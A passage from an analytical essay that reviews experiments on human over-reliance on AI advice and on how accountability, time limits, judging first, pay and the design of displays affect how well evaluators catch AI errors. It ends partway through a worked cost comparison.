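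A more relevant experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is under way and registered to run from October 2025 to December 2027. Participants predict demand for products with or without an AI forecasting tool, and the trial separately varies their trust in the tool and their accountability for its errors. The results should help show whether people who must answer for an AI's mistakes rely on it less, or rely on it more selectively.

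### Leaving responsibility to the machine

Accountability may also fail because people feel that the machine shares the responsibility or has taken it over. Cummings compares this to "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and suggests that people may treat a computer as another member of the group. She recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision. A second evaluator might therefore add less protection than an organisation expects. *Check the box!* describes an earlier flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

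*Why do experts miss AI's errors* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) looked for a related kind of deference among 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI grader. The exercise had five answers, with a list showing which were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks.

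| Average distance from the fair mark | Proposed by a colleague | Proposed by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Proposed mark too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The proposed marks were 3 points away from the fair ones, and on average teachers corrected much of this error. They corrected harsh marks less fully when the marks came from the AI than when they came from a colleague. The gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, but only about 14% before adjustment. For lenient marks, the difference between AI and colleague was small and could easily be due to chance.

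Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment can't directly show whether the AI label changed teachers' ability to tell right marks from wrong ones or their threshold for accepting a mark. But the list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, whoever had proposed the 5, so the label probably didn't make teachers less able to see the error. It seems more likely that they could see it but were less willing to overrule the AI, which would be a change in the threshold.

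Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh marks stand partly because they saw the AI as competent and responsible for its decision. I find this explanation weak. Teachers rated the grader's qualities only after giving their own marks, so they might have adjusted the ratings to fit those marks. The paper also reports that teachers thought the AI less able than a human colleague even when its mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with their deferring to its superior ability.

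The experiment did not vary the teachers' own accountability, so it doesn't directly support any accountability rule. However, the Greek teachers deferred more to the AI when it was too strict, and evaluators who did the same would reject good outputs. Organisations worry mainly about evaluators who approve bad outputs because an AI approved them, but a rule under which reviewers checked only approvals would miss these mistaken rejections.

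### Advice that is easy to defend

A reviewer may ask an accountable evaluator why she didn't check the AI's output if she followed it and it was wrong, or why she thought she knew better if she overruled it and it was right. Fear of the first question encourages her to check, while fear of the second makes it safer to agree with the AI.

The second fear may be strong where mistakes can lead to lawsuits. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) argues that psychiatrists who worry about defending their decisions may defer more to automated risk scores, even though they remain legally responsible. The paper bases this argument on research in other fields and acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited.

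*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examines whether managers rely more on algorithms for figures they must report to outsiders, who may question them, than for internal decisions. In the experiment, members of the general public estimated the value of a house they imagined owning. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell the house, while others had to report it on a business loan application.

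After making a first estimate, participants received advice from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured the "weight of advice", which is usually calculated as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, hears $340,000 and ends at $330,000 has moved three-quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75.

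When participants didn't know how accurate the adviser was, they gave the algorithm more weight if they had to report the figure than if they were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues think this is because people want a reported figure to look objective, and regard algorithms as unbiased. In a second experiment, people making a report preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly when told to aim for objectivity than when told to aim for accuracy.

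Some participants learned that their adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This made them rely more on the estate agent in both situations, and more on the algorithm when they were deciding whether to sell. It increased reliance on the algorithm much less when they had to report the figure, perhaps because accountable people paid more attention to the possibility that the algorithm was wrong. Showing evaluators an AI's error rate might therefore make them less swayed by advice that merely looks objective.

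These experiments measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether moving made them more accurate, so they can't show any change in discrimination. Applying for a loan also differs from selling a house in other ways, since an applicant may want the house to look valuable. Still, the results suggest asking evaluators to justify the accuracy of a verdict rather than its objectivity, because someone who has to look objective can cite the algorithm.

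### How blame moves the threshold

The two fears can be combined in one formula, much like the earlier one for pay. Let f be the blame an evaluator expects for following the AI when it is wrong, and o the blame for overruling it when it is right. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should overrule the AI when the probability that it is wrong exceeds

o / (o + f)

An evaluator whose reviewer is four times as harsh about mistaken overrides as about missed errors can minimise blame by overriding the AI only when she is at least 80% sure it is wrong. This threshold doesn't make her better at estimating that probability. Blame helps her tell correct outputs from wrong ones only if it also gets her to look for evidence.

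Unequal reviewing has the same effect as unequal blame. Suppose an organisation reviews every override but only one in ten of the cases where an evaluator agreed with the AI. The expected blame for following a wrong recommendation then falls to a tenth, and the evaluator has reason to overrule the AI only if she is at least 91% sure it is wrong. Many organisations probably do something like this unintentionally, since an override looks like an exception that needs an explanation.

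Requiring evaluators to explain only their overrides makes overriding the AI more work than agreeing with it, as did the typed corrections in Beck and colleagues' experiment. An organisation can correct this by reviewing agreements and overrides at the same rate and asking for the same kind of reasons for both. It could also refuse to accept the AI's recommendation as a reason, so that evaluators have to cite their own evidence. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) predicts that teachers will check an AI's output more if a competent audience asks how they used it, and may become defensive if the audience cares only about results. Nobody appears to have tested these rules on evaluators of AI outputs.

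Reviewing only the AI's recommendations would do little about errors of omission, because there is no recommendation to discuss when the AI has flagged nothing. The reviewer also has to sample outputs the AI did not flag and ask the evaluator what she checked in them.

Even a well-designed review can't help an evaluator who has no chance to check. Cummings describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the war in Iraq, killing three people. The operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision.

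## More time and enforced delay

More time is the obvious remedy when people have no chance to check, as with the Patriot operators. An organisation can lift a deadline that makes evaluators hurry, make them wait before an AI's advice appears, require them to record their own judgement before they see the advice, or set aside time for them to look things up. Time for research carries a particular risk, because evaluators can use it to become surer of a wrong answer.

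### Lifting a deadline

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans whether each of 32 political headlines was accurate. Half the headlines were true, and participants earned 5 pence for each one they judged correctly. About half the participants had to answer within six seconds or lose the payment for that headline, while the others had no time limit.

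| | No limit | Six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| Discrimination (on much the same scale as d′) | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Readiness to call a headline true (0 is neutral) | −0.39 | −0.34 |

The deadline made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, by well more than the margin of error. It had no clear effect on their threshold for calling a headline false, since both groups leaned about equally towards that answer. Lifting a deadline therefore seems to make people less likely both to believe false headlines and to reject true ones, which suspicion alone can't do.

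Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked participants to judge each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of five dots. The second time, they had neither constraint, and they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. They had become better at telling true headlines from false ones, and slightly less inclined to believe headlines overall.

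Asking a question twice may hint that the first answer was wrong. Bago, Rand and Pennycook warn in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* that participants' guesses about what researchers want may have influenced earlier experiments on deliberation. But *Fake news, fast and slow* also included a group who answered only once, with no time limit, and so received no such hint. This group told true headlines from false ones better than the hurried group did on its first attempt, though the memory task could explain part of the difference.

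A third experiment tested falsehoods written by an AI. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 people three news items a day on their phones for two weeks. Some items were true, and others contained false information inserted by the language model GPT-4. Participants were randomly given either seven seconds or unlimited time to read an item, then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 with no time limit. With unlimited reading time, true items scored about 1.1 points higher than false ones. The seven-second limit reduced this gap by about a quarter despite the unlimited time for rating, mainly because people found the false items more believable.

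These deadlines were extremely short. In Sultan and colleagues' pilot, people with no limit typically took 6.9 seconds, so the six-second deadline cut many participants off. The Gemini raters already averaged 2.4 minutes per sentence, and these experiments can't show whether ten minutes would have been better. Participants were also judging from what they already knew, so a few more seconds could help them use that knowledge but add little to it.

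More time did not make people less reliant on misleading cues. Sultan and colleagues found that participants were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, and this tendency was slightly stronger without a deadline. An evaluator with plenty of time might still accept an output because it repeats a common misconception.

### Hurrying people who have AI advice

People under time pressure also seem to rely more on machines. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, the average weight that 28 participants gave to the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The weight was measured much as in the house-value experiment. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. It treats the effect as well enough established to test a new measure of reliance, on the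 reasoning that a valid measure should give higher scores to people who have one hour for a coding task than to people who have four.

But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Both results are plausible, because someone in a hurry may take the AI's answer for lack of time to work out their own, while someone with more time may read the AI's reasons and find them convincing. Neither result shows whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

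The usual argument for giving people more time with AI advice comes from research on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes people as starting from the AI's answer and gradually adjusting away from it. Adjusting takes time and effort, so people can reasonably stop before they have adjusted enough. On this view, extra time should reduce anchoring.

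That only follows if people spend the extra time on something that moves them away from the AI's answer. If they spend it reading the AI's explanation or looking for facts that fit the answer, they may move closer to it.

### Waiting and judging first

A more deliberate way to slow people down is a "cognitive forcing function", an obstacle meant to interrupt quick, habitual reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring people to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

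*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such obstacles with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table combines the results for the three obstacles.

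| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Obstacle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance, but they undid less than half of the damage done by the AI's wrong suggestions. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without any AI still did far better than people who had the AI and the obstacles.

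The obstacles didn't improve overall accuracy either, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. From the averages in the table, their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If we count any departure from the AI's suggestion as a rejection, d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. So the obstacles seem to have made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

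Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three obstacles, but their experiment doesn't show that a 30-second wait works by itself. They expected the wait to work because people would use it to form their own answer, then compare the AI's explanation with that answer. An evaluator who has already read an output and must wait 30 seconds to press "Approve" can't form her own answer before seeing the AI's, and she may just look at something else until the button works.

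*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested a single measure, having people judge a case before they see the AI's assessment. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. The AI's assessment matched the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it.

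| Correct when the AI was wrong | AI's assessment first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision on the AI's assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's assessment did much better at first, but most of their advantage disappeared once they saw it, and what remained could easily be due to chance. Of the 49 people in this group who had judged correctly on their own, at least 17 changed their answer. Only 10 of the group's 74 members ended up fully agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on "medium".

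The researchers repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Again, judging first made people's own judgements more accurate on those three cases. But after seeing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Judging first may also deprive people of good advice. In the first experiment, 63.2% of those who had seen the AI's assessment correctly judged both cases that the AI got right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. The second experiment, which used a finer scale, found no significant difference of this kind.

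An evaluator's first judgement is therefore most useful if she can't overwrite it. An organisation could save it, compare it with the AI's verdict and send any disagreement to a third party. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, with the AI providing a second opinion and an outside auditor or committee making the final decision. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who gave a prediction before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate group, so judging first can still help when people are able to revise their answer.

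Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before they saw the AI's advice, and only four showed the advice from the start (some studies did both). If answering first protects people even partly, studies that do this may underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where the AI's verdict appears immediately.

Evaluators also need enough time for their first judgement. Bago and colleagues found that, with politically neutral headlines, people who gave a hurried first answer were still less discerning on their unhurried second attempt than people who answered only once. Those who answered twice seem to have become anchored to their initial mistakes.

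Evaluators could sketch their own answer to the user's question before reading the chatbot's. If a second AI also rates the chatbot's answer, as in the Gemini study, evaluators could record their verdict before seeing the second AI's rating.

### Time that people choose to spend

An organisation that relies on its own records instead of these experiments can easily be misled about whether taking longer reduces mistakes, because evaluators may spend more time on harder outputs. Suppose an evaluator spends two minutes on each easy output and gets 90% right, and spends ten minutes on each hard output and gets 60% right. If she had stopped after two minutes on the hard outputs, she would have got only 50% of them right. The extra time helped, but in her records she is least accurate when she takes longest.

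The opposite mistake is also possible. Like the pilots who felt accountable, evaluators who take longer may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as knowing more about the subject.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes took longer to decide and tended to defer more to an AI's wrong advice. The extra time might have made the advice more persuasive. But the higher stakes might equally have made people both slower and more afraid to overrule the AI, in which case limiting their time would not have helped.

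The same problem affects a reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues of an experiment that Bowman and others published in 2022. In that experiment, people who could question a language model answered more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues counted the messages people sent in each conversation and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were less likely to end in the right answer.

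| Average messages sent, factual questions | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Replication | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original study and 15% lower odds in the replication. The relationship was not significant for questions about a text.

Hard questions may have led to both long conversations and wrong answers, which is at least as likely as long conversations having confused people. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A person and a model can do better together than either alone in this way, even if the person never catches an error by the model. So the reanalysis weakens the evidence for cross-examination, but it doesn't show that people would have done better by stopping sooner.

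### Twenty minutes of research

In the study of GPT-3.5 described earlier, participants could only question the model. Recchia and colleagues ran a second study in which evaluators could check a model's claims elsewhere. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain who had satisfactorily completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban.

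For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. They gave a final estimate after researching the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding other AI systems. About half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check its answer.

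| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and research | 73% |
| Research without AI (ten people) | 73% |

After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer unread, and about as accurate as ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. Those ten people's scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main study, and two scored only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but the group without AI was too small to confirm this and was not randomly assigned.

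The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, on average, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Suppose GPT-4 defends a translation by explaining six words, and its only mistake is on the sixth, which decides the question. Someone who looks up the first five will find that GPT-4 explained them all correctly.

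Participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research, even when they were paid extra for answering correctly. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 per question regardless of their answers. The other 39, in a second wave, earned the same amount plus $15 for each correct answer, a far larger incentive than the prize in Beck and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers also changed the instructions and recruited different people for the second wave, so comparing the waves doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

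GPT-4's research questions didn't help either. In the first wave, people who received them were slightly less accurate than those who didn't (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), and in the second wave the difference wasn't significant. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Still, the research helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. They moved further towards GPT-4's answers when these were right than when they were wrong, though they should not have moved towards the wrong ones at all.

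Recchia and colleagues did not randomly assign participants different amounts of time, so the study can't show that 20 minutes was worse than five, or that an hour would have been better. They measured the rise in confidence by comparing the same people before and after their research, and had no comparison group that spent 20 minutes without searching. Participants in the second wave could take longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether extra time helps or harms people who start by believing the wrong answer.

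In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) conclude from five experiments that searching online to evaluate false news can make people more likely to believe it. Searching can therefore also backfire outside AI outputs and obscure subjects like Lojban.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so the ratings might have fallen without the search.

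The viewers also seem to have doubted the videos from the start, whereas the freelancers had good reason to expect GPT-4 to be right. In both cases, people became more confident in what they already tended to think. If that is generally true, research time will help most with outputs that already look suspicious and least with convincing errors.

### When extra minutes help

A simple model shows how more time can either help or harm. Suppose the log-odds that an evaluator accepts a wrong output after t minutes are

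L₀ + (s − v)t

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of accepting to the chance of rejecting, so zero means a 50% chance of accepting. L₀ describes how convincing the output is at first. The pull of persuasive material, s, is how much it raises the log-odds per minute, and the pull of independent verification, v, is how much it lowers them per minute. Independent verification here means checking claims against sources that the output's author doesn't control.

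Take an evaluator who is undecided at first, so that L₀ is 0. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Minutes spent | Wrong outputs accepted if s = 0.05 and v = 0.10 | Wrong outputs accepted if s = 0.10 and v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 38% | 62% |
| 20 | 27% | 73% |
| 40 | 12% | 88% |

More time strengthens whichever influence on the evaluator is already stronger. Over the 3 to 10 minutes that evaluators had in one experiment on RLHF outputs, these rates would change acceptance by only about 4 to 12 percentage points in either direction.

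A convincing first impression takes a long time to undo. If an evaluator starts with an 80% chance of accepting a wrong output, L₀ is about 1.39. With the more favourable rates, that chance would take 28 minutes to fall to 50%. In the 2.4 minutes that the Gemini raters spent on an average sentence, it would fall only to 78%.

For right outputs, verification and persuasion both favour acceptance, so its log-odds are L₀ + (s + v)t. With either set of rates, an initially undecided evaluator would accept 95% of right outputs after 20 minutes, which makes it possible to calculate her discrimination.

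| After 20 minutes | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification stronger (s = 0.05, v = 0.10) | 27% | 95% | 2.3 |
| Persuasion stronger (s = 0.10, v = 0.05) | 73% | 95% | 1.1 |

Her d′ was zero at the start, so it improves even when persuasion is stronger. She accepts more wrong outputs because all outputs have become more convincing, but the right ones have gained more. The freelancers' confidence changed in much the same way. In such a case, cutting the evaluator's time would lose useful evidence, and she would do better to keep the time and raise her threshold for acceptance. But if v is zero, right and wrong outputs become more convincing at the same rate, and extra time does not improve her discrimination.

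How she uses each minute determines s and v. Rereading a fluent explanation raises s, and so does asking the model to defend it, unless the model contradicts itself. A web search can also raise s if she looks up only the claims that are easiest to confirm. To raise v, she has to check the claim the answer depends on and look for evidence that would show it is wrong.

The pulls of persuasion and verification are unlikely to stay constant in practice. The first good source may settle a question in two minutes, and an evaluator who has run out of useful sources may go back to rereading the output. Persuasion and verification also act separately in the model, but a persuasive output can influence which sources the evaluator consults.

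An experiment could vary time and access to evidence separately to measure how these influences change. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a similar design in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They randomly assigned people to have enough time or too little, and to have access to a language model only at the beginning, throughout, only near the end or not at all. A version for evaluators could stop people after 2, 10 or 30 minutes, with or without access to independent sources, and record how many right and wrong outputs they accepted at each point.

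## Combined effects, costs and what evaluators are shown

An organisation could combine accuracy reminders, pay, reviews of evaluators' work and extra time, but the gains may not add up, because pay and accountability both work partly by making people take longer. Holstein and colleagues cite a study by Stone and Ziebart in which people paid for performance took longer, looked at more information and chose more accurately than people whose rewards were random. The review of five decades of experiments found that accountable people also take longer. If both lead an evaluator to make the same extra web search, using both is no better than using one.

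### When two defences overlap

Pay and accountability may overlap when checks are easy and reinforce each other when checks are laborious. Suppose a bonus and the prospect of a reviewer's questions each make a check worth 20 cents to an evaluator. If the effort of checking is equivalent to 15 cents, either defence alone gets her to check, and adding the other changes nothing. If the effort is equivalent to 30 cents, neither defence is enough alone, but together they make the check worth 40 cents, so she does it.

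Extra time should combine better with both, because it provides opportunity instead of motivation. Some older experiments fit this idea. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, studied 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They predicted that time pressure would increase biases such as anchoring, especially among people who feared being evaluated. This implies that fear of evaluation should help most when people have time to act on it. A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, describes three more experiments that strongly confirmed its hypotheses and supported the 1983 findings.

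Lee (2012), in *Incentive contracts and time pressure on audit judgment performance*, found that people making audit judgements performed better when their pay depended on how they compared with others than when they shared in profits. Time pressure lowered overall performance more under the competitive scheme, but performance under that scheme was still higher.

Adding pressure to perform can also change how much people rely on a machine. Carree, Hunton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision aid reliance*, put 403 students under one to four such pressures and gave them a decision aid that was right between 50% and 90% of the time. Reliance rose to a peak as pressures were added, and more pressure could then reduce it. Relying less is sensible if the aid is right half the time, but probably not if it is right 80% of the time.

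No published experiment appears to have tested two of the four defences both separately and together among people who check AI outputs. An organisation that offers its evaluators incentives and also reviews their work is therefore guessing that the combination works better than either alone.

### Pay and bad advice

Researchers have more often tested a defence with and without AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six difficult questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for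 declining.

| Questions answered correctly | No stakes | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 812 people, no AI | 28% | 33% |
| Experiment with 812 people, AI available | 10% | 17% |
| Experiment with 843 people, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Experiment with 843 people, AI available | 11% | 16% |

In the smaller experiment, stakes helped about equally with and without the AI. In the larger one, they helped only people who had the AI, and the same was true in a further experiment with 853 people, where the advice appeared automatically. Stakes seem to have worked partly by making people consult the AI less. In the larger experiment, people consulted it on 4.5 questions with stakes and 5.3 without. But stakes recovered only 5 to 7 of the 17 or 18 percentage points that people lost by having the AI.

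Since the advice was nearly always wrong, the best policy was to ignore it. The experiments therefore can't show whether stakes made people better at telling good advice from bad.

In *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used an AI that gave right and wrong answers at random. Their 359 participants solved trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. People without the AI got 45.8% right. People who could consult it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes two follow-ups, one with a 30-second limit and one with a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback. Neither change removed the harm from wrong answers.

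This is discouraging, because trick questions were the only task on which Enke and colleagues found that higher stakes clearly helped. But Shaw and Nave always paired the bonus with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### What the Gemini raters saw

If bad advice can do more harm than a bonus can undo, it may be better to change what evaluators see. Jain and colleagues tested this in their study of Gemini's answers. Their AI rater judged each of the 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and they measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. Its confidence was 62% or lower on the 280 sentences used in the bonus experiment. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority verdict of several human raters was correct on 71.3%. Leaving the 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

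Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of raters, mainly on the 280 sentences. One group worked unaided. A second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the evidence with the AI's reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. The last group saw a "debate" consisting of two full arguments for opposite verdicts.

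The table compares three of the groups. Its d′ calculation counts a rating that differs from the AI's verdict as a rejection, even if the rater never saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) | 0.95 |

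Adding reasoning and verdicts helped raters when the AI was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. Raters mostly became more willing to agree with the AI, and their discrimination was barely better than unaided raters'. Evidence without the AI's conclusions improved discrimination, perhaps because the AI often found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The improvement from evidence was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it was the only significant gain among nine comparisons with the unaided group, so chance may have exaggerated it. Search results alone made little difference to accuracy (68.7%). Raters who saw the debate were the least accurate (64.9%), though not significantly less accurate than unaided raters. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it.

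The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, showing reasoning and verdicts would work better than showing evidence alone if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. The AI's accuracy was well below that threshold on the 280 sentences but above it on the full set. An organisation that tested displays on all its outputs could therefore choose the wrong one for the difficult cases it sends to people.

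An explanation may also distract people from the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. People relied on the underlying documents in every condition, but used them less when the AI also explained its verdict or its uncertainty. The documents were one click away on the same screen. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

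More AI text doesn't always affect judgement, though. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analysis written by a language model in two tasks, predicting people's incomes and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy or reliance in either task.

The Gemini raters were urged to put quality first, and they also had to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly before starting. Raters with an assistant learned in the tutorial that it made mistakes, and saw another warning above its output for every sentence. These messages did not prevent over-reliance, though they may have reduced it.

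### When raters improve

The bonus that Jain and colleagues offered did not reduce over-reliance. Their study is also one of the few that examine how pay combines with a better display.

| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |

If the two gains had added up, raters with both would have scored about 75%, but they scored slightly less than raters with evidence alone. This could be because motivated raters were already finding some of the same evidence themselves. But the shortfall could also be due to chance, and the group with both did its rating a week later than the other three groups.

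Practice reduced the benefit of evidence too. In a later wave of experiments, unaided raters from the same pool, now more experienced, scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, and showing raters evidence no longer improved scores significantly. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, got 70.0%, significantly worse than unaided raters (p = 0.004). Raters who saw the same display without the confidence scores did not do significantly worse than unaided raters.

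People could take part in several of these later experiments, so the groups were less cleanly separated than before. Still, the result suggests that an organisation should keep a few evaluators working unaided and compare their accuracy with that of evaluators who use the assistant. Otherwise it could go on using an assistant that has started to make its evaluators less accurate.

### Arguments for and against

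Another way to avoid pushing people towards one answer is to show them the case for and against several. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Two of the 12 posts in each feed were illegal, and people had to choose the law that each of the two broke.

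A third of the participants worked unaided. Another third saw one law suggested by an AI, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected. In both groups with AI support, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. For the post the AI got wrong, the strongest arguments in the list were for the wrong law.

| Right law chosen | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
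|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was a near miss, such as confusing hate speech with incitement. Near misses were also the most damaging kind of mistake. The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not rule out a real loss. Their accuracy tests compared the two kinds of AI support only with each other, so they don't show whether either was better than no AI.

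Participants could earn up to £2.00 on top of their £1.60 base pay for choosing the right laws and explaining their choices well. Even so, most of those who saw a single wrong suggestion chose the wrong law.

Trained raters scored participants' explanations for legal coverage, depth of reasoning and other qualities. Participants who saw arguments for and against did not write better explanations than the others. When the AI was wrong, participants made far more wrong choices, but their explanations were not reliably worse. A reviewer who judged participants by the quality of their explanations would therefore have missed much of the difference in accuracy.

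The results look more favourable than those of the Gemini debate, but in both studies, people who saw more than one side were less misled by a wrong AI, and gained less from a right one, than people who saw one side. Sekwenz and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, which made protection against its errors especially valuable. By their figures, a single suggestion would produce more correct choices overall if the AI were wrong less than about 14% of the time.

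### The cost of one more correct judgement

Better displays, bonuses and reviews all take time or money. A team can compare them by dividing the extra time or money spent per output by the increase in the share of correct judgements.

Take 100 sentences like the 280 in the Gemini study, and assume that

- an evaluator spends four minutes on each sentence, close to the raters' actual pace, and earns $12 an hour;
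- evidence, a bonus or a required justification each adds one minute per sentence;
- an evaluator judges 36 sentences in total, and one in three evaluators earns a $12 bonus;
- a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends five minutes on every tenth justification.

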